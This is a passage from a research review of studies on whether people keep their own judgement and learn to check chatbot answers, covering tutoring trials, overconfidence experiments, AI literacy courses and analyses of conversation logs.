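Records of older models' failures can reduce the number of questions needed to test a new model. Saban grouped questions according to which of 17 models had failed them, then tested the eighteenth model on 50 questions spread across the groups. The resulting ranking of its weaknesses had an agreement of 0.81 with its true ranking, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for a ranking from 50 random questions. With 100 questions or more, simpler ways of choosing them did about as well. Saban acknowledges that predictions from similar models become less reliable when the new model is stronger than any in the records, as new releases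 usually are.

Even an up-to-date list of patterns is hard to use if people can't recognise which questions it applies to. Software could identify those questions and display a warning beside the answer. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with people who had not taken the lesson. On the photos, accuracy was 81.4% with the recommendations and 77.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions for GPT-3.5, accuracy was 69.8% with the recommendations and 75.0% without them, and people who saw them took about six seconds longer per question.

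## Studies of unaided skill and self-judgement among AI users

A warning beside an answer can help only while somebody supplies it. A supervisor needs her own judgement most when the model is wrong, because its help is least useful then. Her unaided skill therefore matters even if chatbots, like calculators, will nearly always be available. Tests taken without a chatbot measure how much of that judgement people keep after working with one.

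### Four weeks of judging news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied whether people who discuss the news with a chatbot learn to recognise fake news on their own. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, two weeks apart. Their analysis covers the 67 who completed all three and passed the attention checks.

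Each session began with four news items, each a headline with a picture. Two were real and two were AI-generated fakes. Participants first judged the items alone, then discussed each one with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web. The chatbot agreed with correct judgements and presented evidence to try to change participants' minds about wrong ones. Participants then rated the same items again and judged several new ones without help.

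Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. When people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives both figures as percentages. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, says the fall is relative to "before the study started", which is slightly inaccurate because the week 0 test came after participants' first conversations with the chatbot.

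Nearly all of the decline was on fake news, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real news barely changed. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. If they had simply become readier to believe everything, their accuracy on real news would have risen.

However, the study had no group that judged the same news without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused the decline. The study used only 49 items in total, and the fakes in the last test may have been harder to spot. Participants may also have lost interest by their third session.

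Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants (27%) as "Progressive Learners" based on their written answers. These participants doubted the chatbot at first but later felt that it had taught them something. One complained in week 0 that the chatbot cited no sources, then in week 4 credited it with teaching them to compare several sources. Rani and colleagues state that these people got worse while believing they had got better. But the decline they report is an average for all 67 participants, so the 18 may have done better than the rest. The classification was also loose, since the same participant's answers illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

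This is one of the few studies of a skill of judgement that people practised in conversation with an AI, so it is closer to supervision than a mathematics course is. Believing a fake is also similar to accepting a wrong answer. But participants didn't have to judge the chatbot. Before the study, Rani and colleagues had removed the six items that it misclassified, so it was nearly always right about the rest, and people who came to trust it were right to do so. The study can't show whether they would have noticed if the chatbot had been wrong. At most, it suggests that people can get worse at checking something while they work with a reliable assistant.

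### Answers and hints

A trial in a Turkish high school had a comparison group, so it gives firmer evidence that a chatbot can leave people less able to work alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 mathematics students into three groups. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, a version designed with teachers' help that gave hints instead of answers. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

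During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the comparison group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On an exam that everyone then took without help, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than the comparison group, and the GPT Tutor students did about the same. These percentages are relative, so if the comparison group had averaged 30 marks out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 25.

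Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", letting it solve problems they needed to practise. GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented this harm, but its students learned no more than students who had only a textbook, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores. Both chatbots would have looked successful from the practice scores alone.

Hints also can't help students who don't ask for them. Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the online learning platform Khan Academy, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

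Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year, a small effect. They rose about 1.3 places each term on a national scale of 100. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar gains per hour of practice. The trial compared the whole programme with the usual lessons, so it can't show how much Khanmigo contributed, but Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to practice.

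Students rarely used the tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions (39%) or clicks on suggested prompts (24%). Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students didn't message the tutor more often.

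The students in the geometry studies also tended to try again after several errors instead of requesting a hint. This problem could be worse with a chatbot that teaches supervision. A student on Khan Academy finds out when she gets a sum wrong, but a bookkeeper who accepts a wrong filing date has no sign of the mistake, so she has no reason to ask for help.

### Coaching after every mistake

A tutor can also step in without being asked. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested such a tutor with 400 American adults who could not set up a simple equation for the length of a fence. Participants practised on three problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt. Some saw only the correct equation. Others also saw a general explanation, either by itself or with an AI model's account of what they had got wrong.

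The remaining participants talked to a Socratic tutor, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked questions to lead them to the answer. The tutor had the correct equation and was told to withhold it, but revealed it if the participant hadn't found it after six replies. In one problem, a yard has a 10-foot gate in one side of length x, and the owner has 500 feet of fencing. One participant left out that whole side and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the equation would be without a gate, then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

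With the tutor's help, participants corrected 64% of their errors. Everyone took an unaided test immediately after practice. The table shows average scores, the length of the practice session and participants' agreement that the lesson had prepared them well.

| Feedback | Practised skills | A related skill | Several skills combined | Minutes of practice | Felt well prepared (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
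| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Explanation of the learner's own error | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 4.7 |

People with the Socratic tutor scored nine points higher on the practised skills than the average of the two groups that read explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The result was barely statistically significant, and the tutor had no detectable benefit on the other questions. It also took nearly twice as long as the other kinds of feedback, and people might have learned as much by spending the extra six minutes on more problems.

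People with the Socratic tutor felt much better prepared for questions about such equations, but they did no better on two of the three kinds of question. A rating from 1 to 6 can't be compared directly with a test score, so this doesn't prove they were overconfident.

### What separates gain from dependence

The table compares how each chatbot helped people and how they did without it.

| Study | What the chatbot gave | When it helped | Unaided result |
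|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | A verdict with evidence | After people judged the item | 15 points lower by week 4; no comparison group |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Answers | On request | 17% worse than with textbooks |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | On request | About the same as with textbooks |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Hints and questions | Mostly on request | Small gain, similar to practice without AI |
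| Asher and colleagues | Questions | After every error | 9 points better than explanations on practised skills |

People did worse alone after using chatbots that supplied the answer. Making people try first is apparently not enough to prevent this, because Rani and colleagues' participants always judged the news before the chatbot gave its verdict. However, they didn't have to find the mistake in their judgement. The Socratic tutor made people find their mistakes, whether or not they asked for help.

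The comparison is only suggestive, since the studies differ in subject and age group, among other things. Bastani and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot directly, but GPT Tutor combined teachers' input with hints, so the study can't separate their effects. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that their tutor combined a second attempt, simpler questions and an encouraging tone, and that any of these might explain its benefit.

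The results from the conversations about news are similar. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be less accurate about fakes during the conversation (correlation −0.18) but more accurate alone afterwards (0.29). When it asked how confident they were, they tended to be less accurate alone (−0.42). Asking about confidence is meant to improve calibration, and it may not have caused the lower accuracy, since the chatbot may have asked mainly when people seemed confused. These correlations appear to be based on only 48 cases, and the researchers did not assign the questions at random.

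Oreopoulos and Low also describe an experiment in a single class that varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. The tutor made students more accurate on the next question, but on a short test a week later the benefit was small and could have been due to chance. They cite other trials with better results. Students at Harvard learned about twice as much physics from an AI tutor designed for their course as from a class, though they were tested immediately afterwards. In Ghana, pupils who used a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp twice a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils who did not.

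A lesson in supervision could use the Socratic tutor's method. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a summary of a contract that leaves out a penalty clause. A chatbot's questions could lead her to identify the clauses that mention money and then look for each one in the summary. She would discover the omission herself and practise a check she could use on the next contract. But Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the correct equation, while a chatbot that wrote the summary may not detect that the clause is missing.

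### Estimating a score achieved with ChatGPT

Supervisors also need to know how well they and the model are doing together. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of this, led by Aalto University in Finland. In one, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with a ChatGPT window beside each problem, and they had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem.

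Participants solved an average of 13.0 problems with ChatGPT. In an earlier study, people solved 9.5 of the same problems without AI, so ChatGPT seems to have helped considerably. But the participants who used ChatGPT thought they had solved 16.5, an overestimate of 3.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers.

They were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people reading a chatbot's answers.

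The other study included a group without AI, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates.

| | Problems solved | Participants' estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated themselves by about four problems whether or not they had ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised their scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so there is no sign in this study that using it made people more overconfident. In a statistical model comparing the first study's participants with the earlier sample, people with AI did show a stronger tendency to overestimate themselves, but that comparison used data from two separate studies.

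Participants also misjudged ChatGPT, and this mistake may matter more for supervision. Before starting the first study's 20 problems, they predicted that ChatGPT alone would solve 16.5. Afterwards they estimated 17.7, which was about four too many. The spread of the answers suggests that a few people typed impossible numbers, but the estimate also rose by more than a point in the groups that seem free of such answers. Working with ChatGPT for about 40 minutes had not corrected people's opinion of it, and may have made it less accurate.

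Participants gave themselves few chances to notice ChatGPT's errors. They sent almost 12,000 messages, but only 3,074 remained after the researchers filtered out those that largely copied the question. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% reported relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in questions without examining the answers. To estimate their own scores, these participants mostly had to estimate how well ChatGPT had done.

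### Why the link with AI literacy says little about lessons

Participants in the first study also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (correlation 0.21). Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The study didn't teach participants about AI, so it can't show whether such lessons would do harm, as they might if Welsch is right about the cause.

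A more ordinary explanation is that some people rate themselves highly at everything. Suppose two people know equally little about AI and both solve 13 problems. The more self-assured one claims to understand how AI works and guesses that she solved 18, while the other admits that she doesn't understand it and guesses 14. Across many such pairs, people who claimed more knowledge would overestimate their scores more, even if real knowledge had no effect. Ruling this out would have required a test of what people knew about AI.

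The order of the questions also matters, because participants rated their literacy after working with ChatGPT and estimating their scores. Someone who believed she had just solved 18 problems with ChatGPT's help might well decide that she was good with AI. Her overconfidence would then have raised her literacy rating, rather than resulting from her literacy.

The correlation is also small. Differences in claimed technical understanding account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The questionnaire's other two parts, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, are closer to what a lesson in supervision would teach, but neither was significantly related to overestimation. None of the three parts was related to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

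Self-ratings may not show who has had a useful lesson. The French workshop changed how pupils used a chatbot, but Clerc and colleagues found no clear change in any single part of the pupils' self-ratings. To find out whether lessons cause overconfidence, researchers would have to assign the lessons at random and compare people's estimates of their own performance with their scores.

The correlation is still useful to an employer deciding who should check a chatbot's work. The study gives no evidence that staff who say they understand AI will judge that work better than their colleagues.

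### Whether the dependence lasts

People who score lower soon after using a chatbot may only have become passive for a while and would recover with a little practice, so the lower score doesn't show that they have lost a skill. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that the decline in the news study appeared immediately after people used the chatbot. They had just spent a long conversation letting it do the checking. Testing them after weeks without it would be a better measure of lasting dependence, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the decline might persist, worsen or reverse over a longer period.

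The Turkish trial had only four sessions, and Asher and colleagues tested people minutes after the lesson. Testing even a few weeks later might change the results, since skills learned quickly can also fade quickly.

The Khanmigo trial did last long enough to look for such effects. In tests the autumn after the first year, students who had been in the Khanmigo grades scored 0.005 standard deviations higher than the others, with a margin of error from about −0.05 to +0.06. At the end of the second year, students who had moved from those grades into one without Khanmigo were 0.06 standard deviations ahead of students who had never had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely, but the students wrote to the tutor so rarely that they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

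Heavy use over months may have a different effect. Rani and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors who used AI to help detect cancer during colonoscopies and became worse at detecting it without AI. The result is more relevant to people who use AI every day because the doctors were trained professionals doing their normal work. But the study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

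The age of the models is another limit. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and the participants in the news and logic studies used GPT-4o, both long out of date. Gemini 3.5 Flash is more recent. Better models could make dependence worse, because people who copy the answers will be right more often and have less reason to practise. Better models could also reduce dependence by asking better questions and detecting when a learner is confused. The existing trials can't show which effect is larger.

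Most of these tests also measured whether people could do a task, not whether they could catch a model's mistakes in it. The Turkish students, for example, never had to mark GPT-4's solutions after the exam. Some of those who had copied from GPT Base might have learned which kinds of problem it got wrong, even though they couldn't solve those problems themselves.

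## Deployed courses in which a model teaches and grades its own use

AI Foundations, a course that OpenAI launched in December 2025, is the clearest example of a model teaching people to use it. Learners try work tasks in ChatGPT and get feedback from it. OpenAI wants to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, so even if the course has only a small effect on how people check ChatGPT's answers, that effect would matter.

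### Two courses with the same name

The first pilot partners included Walmart, John Deere, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and the Office of the Governor of Delaware. People who complete the course earn a certification and can earn a broader one by taking more courses and completing a project. OpenAI plans to connect these credentials to a jobs platform, so employers may rely on them when hiring.

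Coursera, an online course company, supplies the app that runs the course, according to Coursera's *Helping educators build AI confidence with OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*. Credly distributes the credentials. OpenAI expects Coursera, Credly and ETS, the testing organisation behind the GRE, to help the certification meet high standards, including "psychometric rigor". A rigorous test gives consistent scores and measures the skill its designers intended, but that skill may be writing prompts rather than catching ChatGPT's errors.

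In autumn 2026, the certification app was still invitation-only and limited to organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu accounts, according to OpenAI's help page.

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) released another course called AI Foundations on OpenAI Academy, its free training site. The course takes 60 to 75 minutes and is open to anyone with a ChatGPT account. Learners who score at least 80% on its assessment earn a badge, but OpenAI states that Academy badges "are not certifications". An employer who sees AI Foundations on a CV can't tell from the name alone which course the applicant took.

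The Academy relies more on people than the certification course does. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) reports that OpenAI is training staff at schools, community groups and other organisations to lead workshops and help participants evaluate results. OpenAI considers the most valuable part of its training to be having time to try AI on one's own work, learning from peers and being coached by its mentors.

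### What the courses teach about checking

Every course here covers some form of checking. OpenAI advertises that the certification app teaches "verification", and the Academy's AI Foundations covers reviewing outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, a five-hour course on Coursera, trains teachers to keep a "human in the loop". In Coursera's *Audit Your AI Decisions*, learners judge AI outputs for accuracy, privacy and bias.

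| Course | Teaching | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Foundations, certification | ChatGPT | Final assessment; role-play exercises can return a score and AI-written feedback |
| AI Foundations, Academy | Self-paced course from OpenAI | 10 to 20 questions from a bank of 50 |
| ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers | Two OpenAI employees, with videos and readings | AI marks some assignments |
| Audit Your AI Decisions | Videos and readings | Includes AI-marked assignments |

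The last of these comes closest to teaching supervision. Learners sort their past uses of AI into four categories, two of which, "over-reliant" and "missed-opportunity", resemble overreliance and underreliance. They also practise deciding whether to accept, refine or override an output. But without an answer key, the model that grades them may miss the same errors they do.

Answer keys are harder to provide when learners practise on their own work, as OpenAI encourages. A bookkeeper will probably take more interest in her own accounts than in an invented company's. But nobody has listed in advance the errors ChatGPT will make in them, so she won't find out which ones she missed unless ChatGPT or somebody else notices them.

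OpenAI's course descriptions do not mention an assessment in which ordinary users have to find errors in ChatGPT's work. Some of the Academy's 50 questions may require this, but the descriptions don't include them. The Academy's closest course is Evaluate AI Applications, which takes 70 minutes and teaches developers to build tests for their software and diagnose its failures. The bookkeeper could use something similar for the tasks she gives ChatGPT, but she is unlikely to take a course on building applications.

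The 80% pass mark is also less demanding than it looks. Learners who fail can try again with a new selection of questions. A learner who knows the answers to 35 of the 50 questions in the bank and gets the other 15 wrong has about a 36% chance of passing a ten-question assessment, and about a 74% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if she learns nothing in between. She could also get every question about reviewing outputs wrong and still pass, if these made up no more than a fifth of the assessment.

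Role-play exercises could test supervision better, because learners have to respond to a situation instead of choosing an answer. But the marking is hard to check. Coursera can receive the score and a short AI-written summary, but not the conversation, so it can't re-mark the exercise from what it receives. OpenAI's help pages do not report how often these scores agree with human markers' scores, or whether people who pass catch more errors than they did before the course.

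Princeton CITP's *Make America AI Ready* reviews a seven-day American course delivered by text message, which takes ten minutes a day. The reviewers praise it for consistently emphasising that people must check AI output. A course like this would be a useful comparison for AI Foundations, because it could give the same advice without using ChatGPT as the tutor.

### A school module that marks prompts

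Researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University have published much more about their course. *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a module in which secondary school pupils practise writing prompts for three situations: they want to learn more about cells out of interest, they have a geography quiz the next day, or they are stuck on mathematics homework.

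The pupil writes a prompt, reads the chatbot's reply, then clicks "Check my prompt". GPT-4o marks the prompt on up to six criteria and explains each mark. In the homework problem, for example, a good prompt asks for an explanation rather than the solution. There is no button for checking the chatbot's reply.

The researchers first tried the module in June 2024 in six classrooms in East Asia, with usable data from 111 pupils. Teachers told the pupils that the grader could make mistakes. To check its accuracy, the researchers marked 483 prompts themselves. GPT-4o's marks matched theirs 92% of the time on average. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts met each criterion. If almost every prompt is concise, a grader can be right most of the time by calling them all concise. The last column shows how often a grader would be right if it gave every prompt the more common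 mark.

| Criterion | Prompts that met it | GPT-4o's accuracy | Same mark for every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the topic | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Clear purpose | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Concise | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Gives background | 9% | 96% | 91% |
| Asks for an explanation | 56% | 90% | 56% |
| Doesn't ask for the answer | 64% | 88% | 64% |

GPT-4o was a useful grader on most criteria, but on conciseness it was slightly less accurate than passing every pupil would have been. It sometimes marked prompts as too long because they contained background information, which another criterion required. A pupil who followed the feedback on background could therefore lose a mark for conciseness. GPT-4o also passed a prompt that asked for the steps to solve two equations, on the grounds that the pupil had not directly asked for x and y.

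The pupils improved on one of the four criteria that applied to all three exercises. The share of prompts that gave background information rose from 4% in the first exercise to 11% in the last, which was a statistically significant increase but still only a small minority. The feedback may not have caused the whole improvement, because the last exercise was about a different situation and there was no comparison group.

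Pupils averaged 4.4 out of 6 on a multiple-choice test about using AI, both before and after the module. Many had done well the first time, which left little room for improvement. Yet pupils' confidence that they knew how to use AI for learning rose by 10.4%.

The researchers then wrote a new test and tried it with similar pupils, bringing the total to 11 classrooms. One question showed pupils a prompt and the chatbot's reply, and asked whether the prompt would produce good material for revising. Answering it requires some judgement of the reply, but the researchers used the second study to evaluate the test questions, not what pupils had learned. Neither study measured whether pupils could find errors in a chatbot's answers.

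### Enrolment, ratings and completion

Companies usually report how many people their courses reach. OpenAI says more than 4 million people have engaged with the Academy's content. In November 2026, it announced a £1 million partnership with the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills. These figures show demand for training, but they don't measure its effect on people's ability to check AI.

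Ratings are also easy to misread. Coursera lists 38,743 enrolments for the teachers' course and reports that 98% of learners liked it, but shows only 817 reviews, about 2% of enrolments. People who gave up on the course may have been less likely to review it. Even if everyone had left a review, the ratings wouldn't reflect errors that learners failed to notice.

OpenAI suggests that managers use completion and assessment results to see who is "ready for advanced use". Suppose a company lets only employees who completed the course send ChatGPT's work to clients without a second check. If careful employees are more likely to finish optional courses, those who completed this one may make fewer mistakes than their colleagues even if it taught them nothing. If the company then makes the course compulsory, completion will no longer distinguish the careful employees from the rest.

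Learners must complete a survey before and after the certification course. If the surveys ask about confidence, the answers may improve whether or not learners have gained any skill, as happened in the Carnegie Mellon module. It would be better to test, before and after the course, how well learners judge answers that ChatGPT has already written.

### What conversation logs can show

Companies can also look at how people use a model in their everyday work. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. It used a list of 24 behaviours that the list's designers consider signs of safe and effective AI use. Only 11 of these behaviours, such as asking Claude to explain its reasoning or pointing out missing context, are visible in a conversation.

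In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on Claude's earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the others. Anthropic recommends asking follow-up questions but acknowledges that the relationship may not be causal. A longer conversation gives people more opportunities to question something.

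The 85.7% doesn't describe Claude's users in general either, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. This excludes people who ask one question, accept the answer and leave, the group most relevant to a study of overreliance.

About one conversation in eight produced code, a document or some other finished product. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations. For example, the share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1).

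A polished document may give people less reason to doubt it. Anthropic also considers less worrying explanations, including that accuracy matters less for some of these tasks or that people check the output elsewhere. For example, a programmer will often run Claude's code instead of asking Claude whether it works, which is usually the better check.

A log can make a user seem to have checked an answer less or more carefully than she did. Suppose the bookkeeper gets a filing date from ChatGPT, looks it up on the tax authority's website and finds that it is wrong. If she doesn't return to the chat, her log looks the same as if she had believed the date. Another bookkeeper asks ChatGPT whether it is sure, and accepts the same wrong date when it says yes. Her log shows an attempt to check the date, even though it didn't catch the error.

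The index also doesn't record whether Claude was right. Someone who questions every correct answer and accepts every wrong one would show more of these behaviours than someone who accepts everything, but have worse judgement. A rise in the index could therefore show that people had become more inclined to question Claude, but not that they had become better at choosing what to question.

In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to judge how successful it was in another set of conversations. This lets researchers study far more conversations than people could read. But a model that missed an error when answering can miss it again when judging the conversation, and models tend to predict better results for themselves than for AI in general.

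Anthropic also offers the *AI Fluency Index* as a ten-minute written lesson on its Claude training site, so people can learn its advice from a fixed text. One suggestion is to say to Claude, "Tell me what you're uncertain about." This could help with errors that Claude suspects, but not with those it makes confidently.

### Logs linked to quiz answers

Researchers can learn more from conversation logs when they can also see what people did afterwards. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues analysed 315 conversations from autumn 2023, in which 182 university students used ChatGPT during short quizzes on subjects such as physics and economics. The students normally worked with human peers, but for the first half hour of some sessions they worked with ChatGPT instead. Teaching assistants marked the students' answers.

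GPT-4o labeled each conversation by whether ChatGPT's reply was correct, whether it addressed the question and whether the student followed it. The table combines these labels with the quiz results.

| ChatGPT's reply | Conversations | Student followed it | Right final answer among those who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 (50%) |
| Correct but did not address the question | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 |
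| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 (57%) |

Replies that don't address the question are easy to recognise, and students nearly always ignored them. But they followed wrong replies almost as often as correct, relevant ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much, because 46 answers were wrong after a student ignored good advice, compared with 13 after a student followed wrong advice. But ChatGPT gave good advice almost four times as often as wrong advice. Students made the first mistake in 22% of the cases where the advice was good, and the second in 23% of the cases where it was wrong.

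Accepting good advice was often not enough to get the right answer. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and received the right one, so the conversation log alone would have looked like a success. But she divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because she had used degrees Celsius instead of kelvin.

The last column of the table is puzzling because students who followed wrong replies reached the right answer at least as often as students who followed correct ones. This could be chance, or some replies may have been wrong in ways that didn't affect the students' answers. GPT-4o may also have labelled many correct replies as wrong. Its labels matched human judgements in more than 85% of a small sample of conversations. If it mislabelled 15% of correct replies and 15% of wrong ones, about 45 of the 56 "wrong" replies would have been correct.

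GPT-4o's mistakes may therefore partly explain why the students seemed unable to tell right replies from wrong ones. The teaching assistants had already marked the quiz answers, and with only 315 conversations, people could have marked ChatGPT's replies too.
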